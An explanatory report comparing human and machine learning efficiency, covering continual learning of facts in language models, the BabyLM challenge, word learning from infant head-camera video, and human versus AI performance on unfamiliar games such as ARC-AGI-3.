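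Timo Flesch and colleagues found in 2018 that the order of practice affects people and neural networks differently. Their participants learned by trial and error to sort pictures of trees according to two rules. People who practised one rule for a long stretch and then the other did better on a later mixed test than people whose practice had been mixed throughout. Standard networks trained on one rule and then the other lost the ability to apply the first as they learned the second.

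Part of this difference seems to come from prior knowledge. The networks forgot less if they had first learned, without labels, to represent the tree pictures well. The human advantage was also greatest in people who already saw the pictures in a well-organized way. A learner that already separates a tree's features can attach each rule to a different feature, so learning one rule disturbs the other less.

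The order of facts can matter just as much for language models. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal named zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Some questions tested whether the model could recall a fact, and others tested whether it could use the fact, for example by working out that a zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

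One version of the experiment presented each fact as the same sentence in two formats. The other presented each fact through 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model given repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model given varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

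How well the model remembered an old fact depended mainly on how it learned the ten facts that came afterwards, and hardly at all on how it had learned the old one. Accuracy on the old fact fell to 8–9% when the later facts came as repeated sentences, but was 44–48% when they came as varied examples. Repeating one sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, which may be why it caused more forgetting.

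The model with repeated sentences partly retained some of the facts it had lost. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts on which it failed every question. Learning a fact had made its statement more probable, and typically 69% of that increase remained. About the same share of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. The model seems to have had trouble selecting the right fact as well as storing it, though the researchers did not show that the lost facts could be recovered.

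The experiment did not test people. They would surely also forget some of twenty arbitrary facts, but few would answer questions about zorvathine with whatever they had learned most recently.

### Attempts at continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills without losing old ones. Researchers disagree about how far away it is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new learning, "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His proposed cure builds on a modified version of backpropagation, and he has co-founded a company to develop agents that learn continuously. The strongest recent results on language models come from other methods.

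In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) try to move what a model can do with a prompt into its weights. They use two copies of the same model. The teacher sees a question and an example of a good response, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training shifts its probability for each token toward the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own answers and from a teacher much like itself, its behaviour should change less than if it had to copy an expert's words.

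Researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the new facts but didn't mention any single event.

| How the model got the facts | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
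| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation nearly matched reading, and the facts stayed in the weights. Further pretraining, which simply trains the model on the articles, did poorly even though it is the closest of these methods to how models originally acquire their knowledge.

In a second experiment, the model learned three skills one after another: answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools and answering medical questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, it got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next. With self-distillation, it improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones. This is modest evidence against Byrnes's view that models can't accumulate expertise in the way people do, but three narrow skills are much less than a person learns in twenty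 years of work in a field.

The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning, and the model still loses some older abilities. The method also depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. In the chemistry task, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. If this trend continues, the method should work better still on the much larger models in general use.

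O'Neill and colleagues got less encouraging results with closely related methods on their twenty facts. The model retained 27–31% when it learned from its own answers, compared with 46% after ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model all the disaster facts together, while O'Neill and colleagues changed the weights separately for each fact. Most of the facts O'Neill and colleagues used also contradicted what the model already knew. Twenty separate updates may be a harder test than one large update or three.

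Another approach limits which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a network with a table of a million memory slots, only a few of which are used for each token. To learn a new fact, the method finds the slots that the network uses heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text, and changes only the top 500. Like the hippocampus in the two-system theory, this keeps new information somewhat separate from general knowledge.

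The researchers taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured how much its score fell on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with the memory slots, even though the model learned at least as many of the new facts with the slots. This model had a memory table from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such tables to models that are already pretrained and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

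Models need to replace facts that stop being true as well as remember old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods on new subjects and on facts that change over time. Methods that adapt the prompt adjusted quickly to each new stage but got worse on later tasks. Models trained by distillation accumulated knowledge steadily but had difficulty replacing outdated facts. Compressing the context saved computation but didn't make models much better at learning new tasks.

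## Models trained on the amount of language a child hears

All the methods above update models already trained on far more text than any person has read. Researchers also train networks from random weights on roughly the amount of language a child hears, then test what they have learned without this advantage.

Success in such an experiment is easier to interpret than failure. If the network acquires an ability, that ability can be learned from that amount of language without built-in grammar, though children may still acquire it in some other way. If the network fails, the cause could be its way of learning, its starting point or the data, since a transcript leaves out nearly everything a child sees and does. Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, for example by adding pictures while keeping the number of words the same.

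### The BabyLM challenge

The largest effort of this kind is BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller division. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) bases the larger limit on an estimate that children hear 24 to 84 million words by age 12. The smaller limit corresponds to what a child hears in the first two to five years.

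In the first round, the organizers supplied the text. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, with film subtitles as the largest source. Only 5% came from conversations with children, because fewer than 10 million words of such speech were available as transcripts.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ as little as possible, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

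Another test, MSGS, measures whether a model tends to learn grammatical rules or superficial ones. Researchers first train the model to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. For example, "The big dog barked" belongs to one group and "A dog barked" to the other, either because the first contains an adjective (the grammatical rule) or because it contains the word "the" (the superficial rule). The researchers then present "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the", to find out which rule the model learned. A score of 1 means that it always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always follows the superficial one.

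ELC-BERT, built by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won in 2023. The table compares it with Meta's Llama 2 and the best of the organizers' simple reference models.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 0.29 |
| Reference model | 100 million words | 75% | 0.13 |
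| Reference model | 10 million words | 63% | 0.10 |

The best BLiMP score that year was 86%, about 3 points below the human score. A model can therefore match Llama 2 on this test with a tiny fraction of the text Llama 2 was trained on. The MSGS result is perhaps more surprising, because earlier research had found that similar models needed more than a billion words of training before they favoured grammatical rules overall.

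ELC-BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and each of its layers can use the output of every earlier layer. Warstadt and colleagues attribute much of its success to LTG-BERT, the design it started from, which combines several known improvements to the transformer. But ELC-BERT also went through the 100 million words more than 450 times and the 10 million words more than 2,000 times, so it processed at least 45 billion and 20 billion words respectively, while a child hears most sentences once. Hiding different words on each pass turns the same sentence into a new exercise, which may be why so much repetition kept helping.

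In 2024 Charpentier and Samuel won again with GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill gaps and to predict the next token. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that it came within 2.5 points of people on BLiMP. Entrants could now choose their own text. A third of GPT-BERT's came from the BabyLM collection, a third from educational web pages, and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) calculate that only about 10% of the total was speech to children. Text from a larger model may also pass on some of what that model learned from its far bigger training set, and counting words wouldn't show this.

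### Results since the limit on repetition

The BabyLM organizers noticed in 2024 that entries using more computation tended to do better. Since 2025 they have limited models to about ten passes over the data, because they consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child and unfair to teams with small budgets. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on a range of language tasks, which aren't comparable with the earlier BLiMP scores.

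| Division in 2025 | Best competition entry | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Text with images | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Feedback from a larger model | 54.4 | 54.1 |

The reference models in the first two rows are versions of GPT-BERT retrained under the new limit. No entry in the 100-million-word division beat the previous year's design. Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser won the 10-million-word division with a model whose training focused on the words it predicted least accurately.

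The 2026 round kept the limit on training passes and added a division for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75% on 6 May, about 5 points below the best of 2023. In the 10-million-word division, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists 71.7% for a GPT-BERT reference model in July, compared with ELC-BERT's 80% in 2023. The organizers have rewritten their testing software since 2023, so the years aren't strictly comparable. The limit on passes is still the most likely reason for the drop, so a good part of the early winners' apparent sample efficiency probably came from extra computation.

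Work on other languages is growing. *Right Tool, Right Job* describes a model trained on 100 million words that scored 86% on a similar test in Quebec French, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on 28 models submitted by 18 teams.

### Abilities that did not appear

Models trained on this amount of language are much weaker outside grammar. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports results for a GPT-2 reference model trained on 10 million words. The model scored 51% on a test of basic world knowledge and 52% on a test of inferring that an invented kind of thing has the properties of the larger category it belongs to. Guessing would score 50% on both. In another test, the model was given descriptions of objects being moved between boxes and had to choose what a box contained from five options. It chose correctly 19% of the time, which is no better than chance.

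In conversation, people usually expect a reply to be relevant, truthful and no longer than necessary, and they notice when it isn't. A study that won an award from Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at noticing this.

The models' most serious limitation may be that they are poor at in-context learning, the ability to learn from a prompt. The organizers wanted to put the test instructions in the prompt, but found that training on so little data doesn't reliably produce this ability. They cite earlier research in which the network components responsible for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Models therefore seem to need far more text than a child hears before they can learn quickly from a prompt.

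### Simple sentences first, pictures and feedback

Many entrants tried to make training more like childhood. Parents tend to use short sentences with toddlers, whereas developers normally present text in random order. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* compares this to sitting a baby in front of a web browser that shows random pages all day. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams sorted their text from easy to hard, using measures such as sentence length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, but most found no consistent benefit.

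This seems to conflict with the bug experiment, in which both people and networks did better when they learned a rule before its exceptions. But a short sentence isn't necessarily a clear example of a rule, since "Who's there?" is shorter than "The dog chased the cat" but grammatically stranger. Bazin and colleagues note that choosing what a model practises based on its own progress has had more effect than having people set the order.

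Adding images to training has helped even less. None of the entries in the image division beat the organizers' reference models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 27 on the tests involving images, compared with 50 for the best reference model. This may be partly because entrants received image data that a fixed, separately trained network had already processed, which one workshop paper argued held the models back. The paper's own models, which learned how much to rely on the image for each word, beat the reference models.

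Feedback from a larger model was the closest thing in the challenge to a conversation with a parent. In the winning entry of 2025, a small model continued a story, and a Llama model graded the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. These grades served as rewards in its training with reinforcement learning. The small model scored 54, below the 63 that a GPT-BERT model reached by learning from text alone.

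Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues dropped both divisions in their 2026 call, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, because these had attracted too few entries and produced weak results. Entrants may still use images and feedback in the remaining divisions.

### Learning words from a head camera

A model trained only on text never encounters the things that words refer to. In a 2024 experiment, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University studied how a learner could connect words to things, using 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one baby's head. This was about five days of the child's waking life. The recordings contained some 250,000 spoken words, counting repetitions, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*.

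One part of the model turned a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other part did the same for transcribed speech. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and the words came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. The recordings had no labels matching words to objects. But people say "crib" more often when a crib is in view, so over many examples the model came to produce similar lists for the word and for frames showing a crib.

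The researchers then tested the model much as psychologists test babies. They gave it a word such as "crib" and four pictures, and it had to choose the matching picture. It was right about 62% of the time, according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, whereas guessing would give 25%. Vong stressed that the network had no built-in clues about language. So some words can be learned from a small part of one child's experience by linking what is heard with what is seen, although this result can't show whether children learn them that way.

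The model still got more than a third of the questions wrong, and the test covered only words for things a picture can show. The model was trained on separate frames, which makes a word like "give" hard to learn because a single frame rarely shows who gave what to whom. It also received speech as written words, whereas a baby hears continuous sound and has to work out where each word begins and ends.

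Because a study of one child and one network supports only limited conclusions, the group repeated it with all three children in the same collection of recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) reports that automatic transcription gave the group seven times as much data. Models trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with objects. This held for several kinds of network, with some differences between children.

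A newer collection, BabyView, is much larger. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses 863 hours of it to train two types of model, one that matches pictures with words and one that generates text about pictures. The study also includes 2,550 hours of video from cameras worn by adults and 1,111 hours of instructional videos, so that a child's view can be compared with other video as material for learning.

Video from a child's viewpoint may be hard for models to learn from. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) measured how well speech matched what was in view in 325 hours of BabyView recordings from the families of 19 children. Matches, such as someone saying "look at the ball" when the child can see a ball, were fairly rare compared with the data developers normally use to train such models. That data often pairs photos with captions that describe them, whereas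 a parent may be talking about something that happened yesterday. Half the words in BabyLM's image collection came from captions, which made the task much easier for its models than it is for a child, but they still gained little from the pictures.

### Giving a network a preference for simple rules

All these networks started from random weights. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths asked how much less data a network would need with a better starting point. Their paper, *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, begins with a Bayesian learner that works like the one in the number game. It learns artificial languages, each a set of strings defined by a rule. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. The learner builds possible definitions from a few basic operations and favours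 short ones.

McCoy and Griffiths transferred this preference to a recurrent network through practice. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors*", summarize the procedure, which ran for 25,000 rounds:

1. The Bayesian learner's preference generates a random language, so simple languages come up more often.
2. A copy of the network trains on some strings from that language.
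3. The researchers measure the copy's error on other strings from the same language.
4. They adjust the original network's weights so that the next copy will start from a better place.

The resulting network's weights made it easy to train on a new language, though they weren't trained for any particular one. On 56 test languages, it did about as well as the Bayesian learner with as few as ten example strings, and far better than networks that started from random weights. McCoy and Griffiths also trained it on ordinary English sentences, which Bayesian learners of this kind struggle to handle, and it learned some aspects of English grammar.

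Well and colleagues deny that the network acquired a prior. They argue that a prior assigns a plausibility to every hypothesis and keeps influencing the learner as data arrive, whereas this procedure only supplies favourable starting weights. The dispute is partly about terms, since good starting weights count as prior knowledge in the broad sense.

More seriously, the network's error on new strings rose when Well and colleagues trained it for longer. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes. With about 55 passes, it did worse because it had begun to memorize the examples. A true Bayesian learner wouldn't get worse in this way. The original score also covered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network had seen in training.

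Well and colleagues therefore tested whether the network could count. In the language with equal numbers of a's and b's, they gave it strings of up to 1,000 a's and checked whether it predicted the end of the string after the same number of b's.

| Training strings | Most a's in a training string | Most a's handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

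Well and colleagues regard this as a failure because the Bayesian learner finds the exact rule and can handle any length. But the network had seen only ten strings with at most four a's and then handled 51, so it generalized far beyond its examples. More data didn't improve its performance, which suggests that its ability to count came mostly from the 25,000 practice rounds and remained approximate. The experiment supports the view that a suitable starting point can replace a lot of data, but it can't show whether children have one or where they would get it.

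### Why children might need less

The oldest explanation for children's advantage is that they are born knowing something about grammar. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the sentences a child hears fit countless grammars, yet children reliably learn the right one. He concluded that inborn constraints must rule out most of the alternatives. Linguists call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

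English questions are the standard example. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front to form a question. That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on the sentence's structure, not just its word order. Children rarely make the mistake, even though, according to the argument, they seldom hear sentences that would show the first rule is wrong.

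The BabyLM results count against the strongest version of the argument, at least for the patterns in BLiMP. Transformers have no built-in rules of grammar, yet some trained on 100 million words scored within a few points of people. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who include the organizers, conclude that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized data set, but haven't yet done so in ways plausible for humans.

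In a 2023 experiment that Bazin and colleagues include in their review, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two types of network only on transcripts of conversations with children. The networks learned the general patterns of this speech well, but the questions they produced fitted the wrong rule, based on word order, better than the right one. This result can be taken as support for the view that grammar is innate. Critics of that view can reply that the networks had only the words, while children also know what the speaker means, which helps them greatly to work out which words belong together.

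Another explanation is that children have concepts before they have words for them. Frank included this in 2023 among the likely reasons for the gap. Tenenbaum, quoted in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, argues that today's AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart, whereas people start out intelligent at simple things and build on that. The BabyLM and head-camera experiments don't test this explanation, because they deliberately use models that start without such concepts. McCoy and Griffiths come closest to testing it, but they gave their network a preference for simple patterns in strings, and it still had no concept of a dog or a cup.

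Frank's other candidate explanations are the senses and social exchange. The head-camera models show that a learner can use sight to work out what some words mean. They don't show that sight reduces the amount of language needed to learn grammar, and the weak results of BabyLM's image division are slight evidence that it doesn't. The feedback division tested only a very limited form of social exchange, since grading a model's story is quite different from noticing what a child is looking at and naming it.

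Other researchers emphasize that children choose much of their own experience. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued for decades that young children learn much like scientists, by trying things and seeing what happens. Her *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) contrasts children's intelligence with AI's through three stories, one of them about a digital child. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and colleagues have proposed a framework that combines sensory exploration with social exchange. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Rowland describes babies who explore objects with their hands and mouths, crawl towards new toys and point at whatever interests them. When a baby points at an unfamiliar object and hears "That's a whisk", the baby gets an example of the word when it is most useful.

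None of the experiments on child-sized data gives a model this kind of control. Edman and Fraser's model could train more on words that were difficult for it, which helped, but it could only select from sentences it already had. Exploration therefore remains among the least tested explanations, at least for language, although it is one of the more plausible.

### Grammar scores and transcripts

Even the strongest BabyLM results should be read with some caution, because choosing between two sentences is easier than using a language. People can judge a single sentence as wrong without seeing a correct version beside it. Bazin and colleagues cite a 2026 argument that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mainly on the sentence's meaning, which would make that probability an imperfect measure of grammar. Many of the best models also learned by filling gaps in sentences using the words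 on both sides, whereas people in conversation have to respond before a sentence is finished.

The training text only loosely resembles what a child hears. The winner of the 10-million-word division in 2025 used no speech addressed to children. The standard collection of such speech also includes what the children said, so a model trained on it learns partly from speakers who were still learning the language. Before the 2026 round, the organizers had to clean their own collection after researchers found that it contained more hateful and toxic sentences than the training data of some larger models.

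Recordings come closer to what a child experiences, but automatic transcription loses much of it. The automatic transcripts of BabyView contain about 35 errors for every 100 words spoken. Even a perfect transcript would omit most gestures and glances. Bazin and colleagues doubt that words from a television matter as much to a child as words from a parent who is pointing at something, but a transcript records both the same way.

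## Learning unfamiliar games

In a video game, little happens until the player acts, so good players have to look for informative experiences, whereas a network that learns from transcripts cannot choose what to read next. Games also suit researchers, who can measure experience in moves or minutes and redraw a game to disguise what players would otherwise recognize.

### What people bring to a new game

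Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked 40 people to play a small game without instructions. Players had to get a robot to a princess using ladders and brick platforms while avoiding fire. They finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key inputs. Another 40 people played the same game with new textures that disguised the objects, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent with no prior knowledge needed about 4 million inputs for either version, because it started with no information about what the pictures meant. Disguising the objects therefore cut the human advantage in inputs from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

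For their main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door. They drew several versions of it with the same underlying structure, and 120 people played each.

| What the researchers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6.0 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
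| Empty space looked much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects disappeared | 20 minutes | 40 |

People clearly benefit from knowing what particular objects are for. Nearly everyone took the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. More general expectations mattered even more. People slowed down most when they could no longer tell objects from the background, or rely on similar-looking objects to behave similarly.

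With all these cues hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Because of these dropouts, the average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

Losing these cues made people about 11 times slower. If the same factor applied to the smaller game, people would still need about 100 times fewer inputs than the agent. This estimate is rough, because the two games differed and the larger one was too hard for the agent to finish. People also kept some useful knowledge even in the hardest version, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

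### An agent with built-in theories

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave a machine some of the knowledge that people have. Their agent, EMPA, assumes that a game contains different kinds of objects, that some objects pursue goals, and that something may happen when two kinds touch, such as one object pushing, destroying or picking up the other. A description of a game lists these rules and the conditions for winning and losing. With only ten kinds of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions.

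EMPA weighs these descriptions against what happens in the game, using the same Bayesian rule as in the number game. It uses the most plausible description to simulate different moves and search for a sequence that wins. It also makes some plans only to learn how the game works. If two kinds of objects have not yet touched, it tries to bring them together, even if this takes many moves.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels a player won times the number of levels won per move. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 games and did better than people on roughly two thirds. Double DQN, a standard network for reinforcement learning, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

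EMPA failed badly on many games when the researchers replaced its purposeful exploration with random moves. A player who has to push several boxes into holes before reaching a key will hardly ever do so by chance. So built-in knowledge of objects wasn't enough, and EMPA also needed to use that knowledge to decide what to try next.

The comparison still favours EMPA in two ways. It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find them in an image. It also describes games in a version of the language the designers wrote them in, so its hypotheses were very well suited to the test. Tsividis and colleagues themselves warn against treating Double DQN as a serious rival account of human learning, because it has none of the background knowledge that people bring. The experiment shows that a system with suitable knowledge, good exploration and good planning can learn these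 games as quickly as people do, but not how a learner could acquire that knowledge.

### How a model of the game saves experience

EMPA is a model-based learner. A model-free learner such as Double DQN stores which actions tend to earn reward in which situations, without representing why. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) illustrates the difference with the Atari game Frostbite. A competent player given a new goal can probably change tactics with little or no extra practice, because they know what each action does and can work out a new plan. A model-free learner mostly has to relearn which actions earn reward.

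Butterflies, one of the games used to test EMPA, shows how much a model of a game can reduce the experience needed to learn it. The player must catch butterflies before they reach all the cocoons. Double DQN solved the first four levels in as few as 20,000 moves but failed to solve the fifth within a million, because its obstacles were arranged slightly differently. EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 moves. The rules it had inferred applied to any arrangement, so it could test plans for the new one in simulation, where a failed plan used some computation but no moves.

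AlphaZero could look ahead in chess because its designers had supplied the rules. In an unfamiliar game, the player has to infer the rules first. Language models can now do this by writing a program that behaves like the game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes such a program in Python, checks that it reproduces everything observed so far, simplifies it and uses it to plan. Solomonoff's ideal learner also prefers simple programs, and EMPA also tests candidates against observations. But EMPA's designers chose its concepts in advance, while a language model can draw on what it learned in pretraining.

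Building a model of a game takes effort and may not always be worth it. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared four ways of organizing an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The best result came from letting the game-playing agent decide when to ask another agent to build or repair a model. The researchers ran each version only once, so the ranking could be partly due to luck.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

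The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that we should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure because enough practice can make up for inefficient learning. A program that has played an enormous number of games of Go can play it better than any person and still be useless at everything else. A fair test therefore has to use tasks the system couldn't have practised, and should require only knowledge that everyone has.

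Chollet designed a set of puzzles on this principle, named ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid into the second. The player has to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, people take about 30 seconds per puzzle, and about five minutes on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which often combine several rules.

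For years, models did badly on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. Late that year, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's open competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

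Some of this progress may come from practice. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt for one test didn't say which number stood for which colour. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC puzzles. The foundation considers this strong evidence that the model had seen much ARC material in training. It also points out that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, and repeat this millions of times. A model trained this way would need to learn much less during the test.

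### Games with no stated rules or goal

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and mainly teaches the controls, while later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

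*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a game labelled FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to work out this code and discover that following it completes the level.

ARC-AGI-3 excludes letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". It keeps objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. It is therefore closest to the version of Dubey and colleagues' game in which objects were plain blocks. Players can't see what the objects are for, but they can still see which ones are worth investigating.

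Almost 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one, but a typical player does not complete them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and the player finished every level in only 145 of them (42%). Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished the hardest.

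The score depends on action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs compared with people:

score for a level = (moves in the human baseline / player's moves)²

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 moves. A model that takes 20 moves gets (10/20)², or 25%. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, here 50 moves, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, completing only the first three at the human baseline earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

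A model could therefore get a total of 50% either by finishing every level with about 41% more moves than the baseline, or by playing very efficiently but getting stuck in the later levels.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. In April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median player among those who completed the level, because one lucky run could otherwise set the standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that unusually efficient play on one level can make up for weaker play on another. Together, these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, so they don't explain the much larger increases that followed.

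The baseline is also harder to match than "median" may suggest, because it counts only people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From below 1% to human efficiency

The four models that the foundation tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The table shows the best of these scores and some later results. A harness is the software around a model that controls its input, memory and available actions. The standard harness is the same for every model, while a provider's harness uses the memory features that the developer built for that model.

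| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* details the September results. In a run with maximum reasoning effort and the provider's harness, Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many moves per level.

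Once the strongest models have learned how a game works, they now generally play it with about the same action efficiency as people. Before launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

These games therefore give a very different result from the word counts. If we count only the moves a player makes in a new game, the best models now learn from less experience than the median successful person. The models learn in context, as they do when they read new facts in a prompt, but here they must also find the information by acting.

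Action efficiency excludes reasoning and simulated moves. Byrnes objected to leaving out AlphaZero's simulated practice, and the same objection applies here. It is weaker if the aim is to measure how much a player learns from each real move, since people also think before they act. Astra's 99.9% run still used considerable computation, costing $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

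### How much credit belongs to the harness

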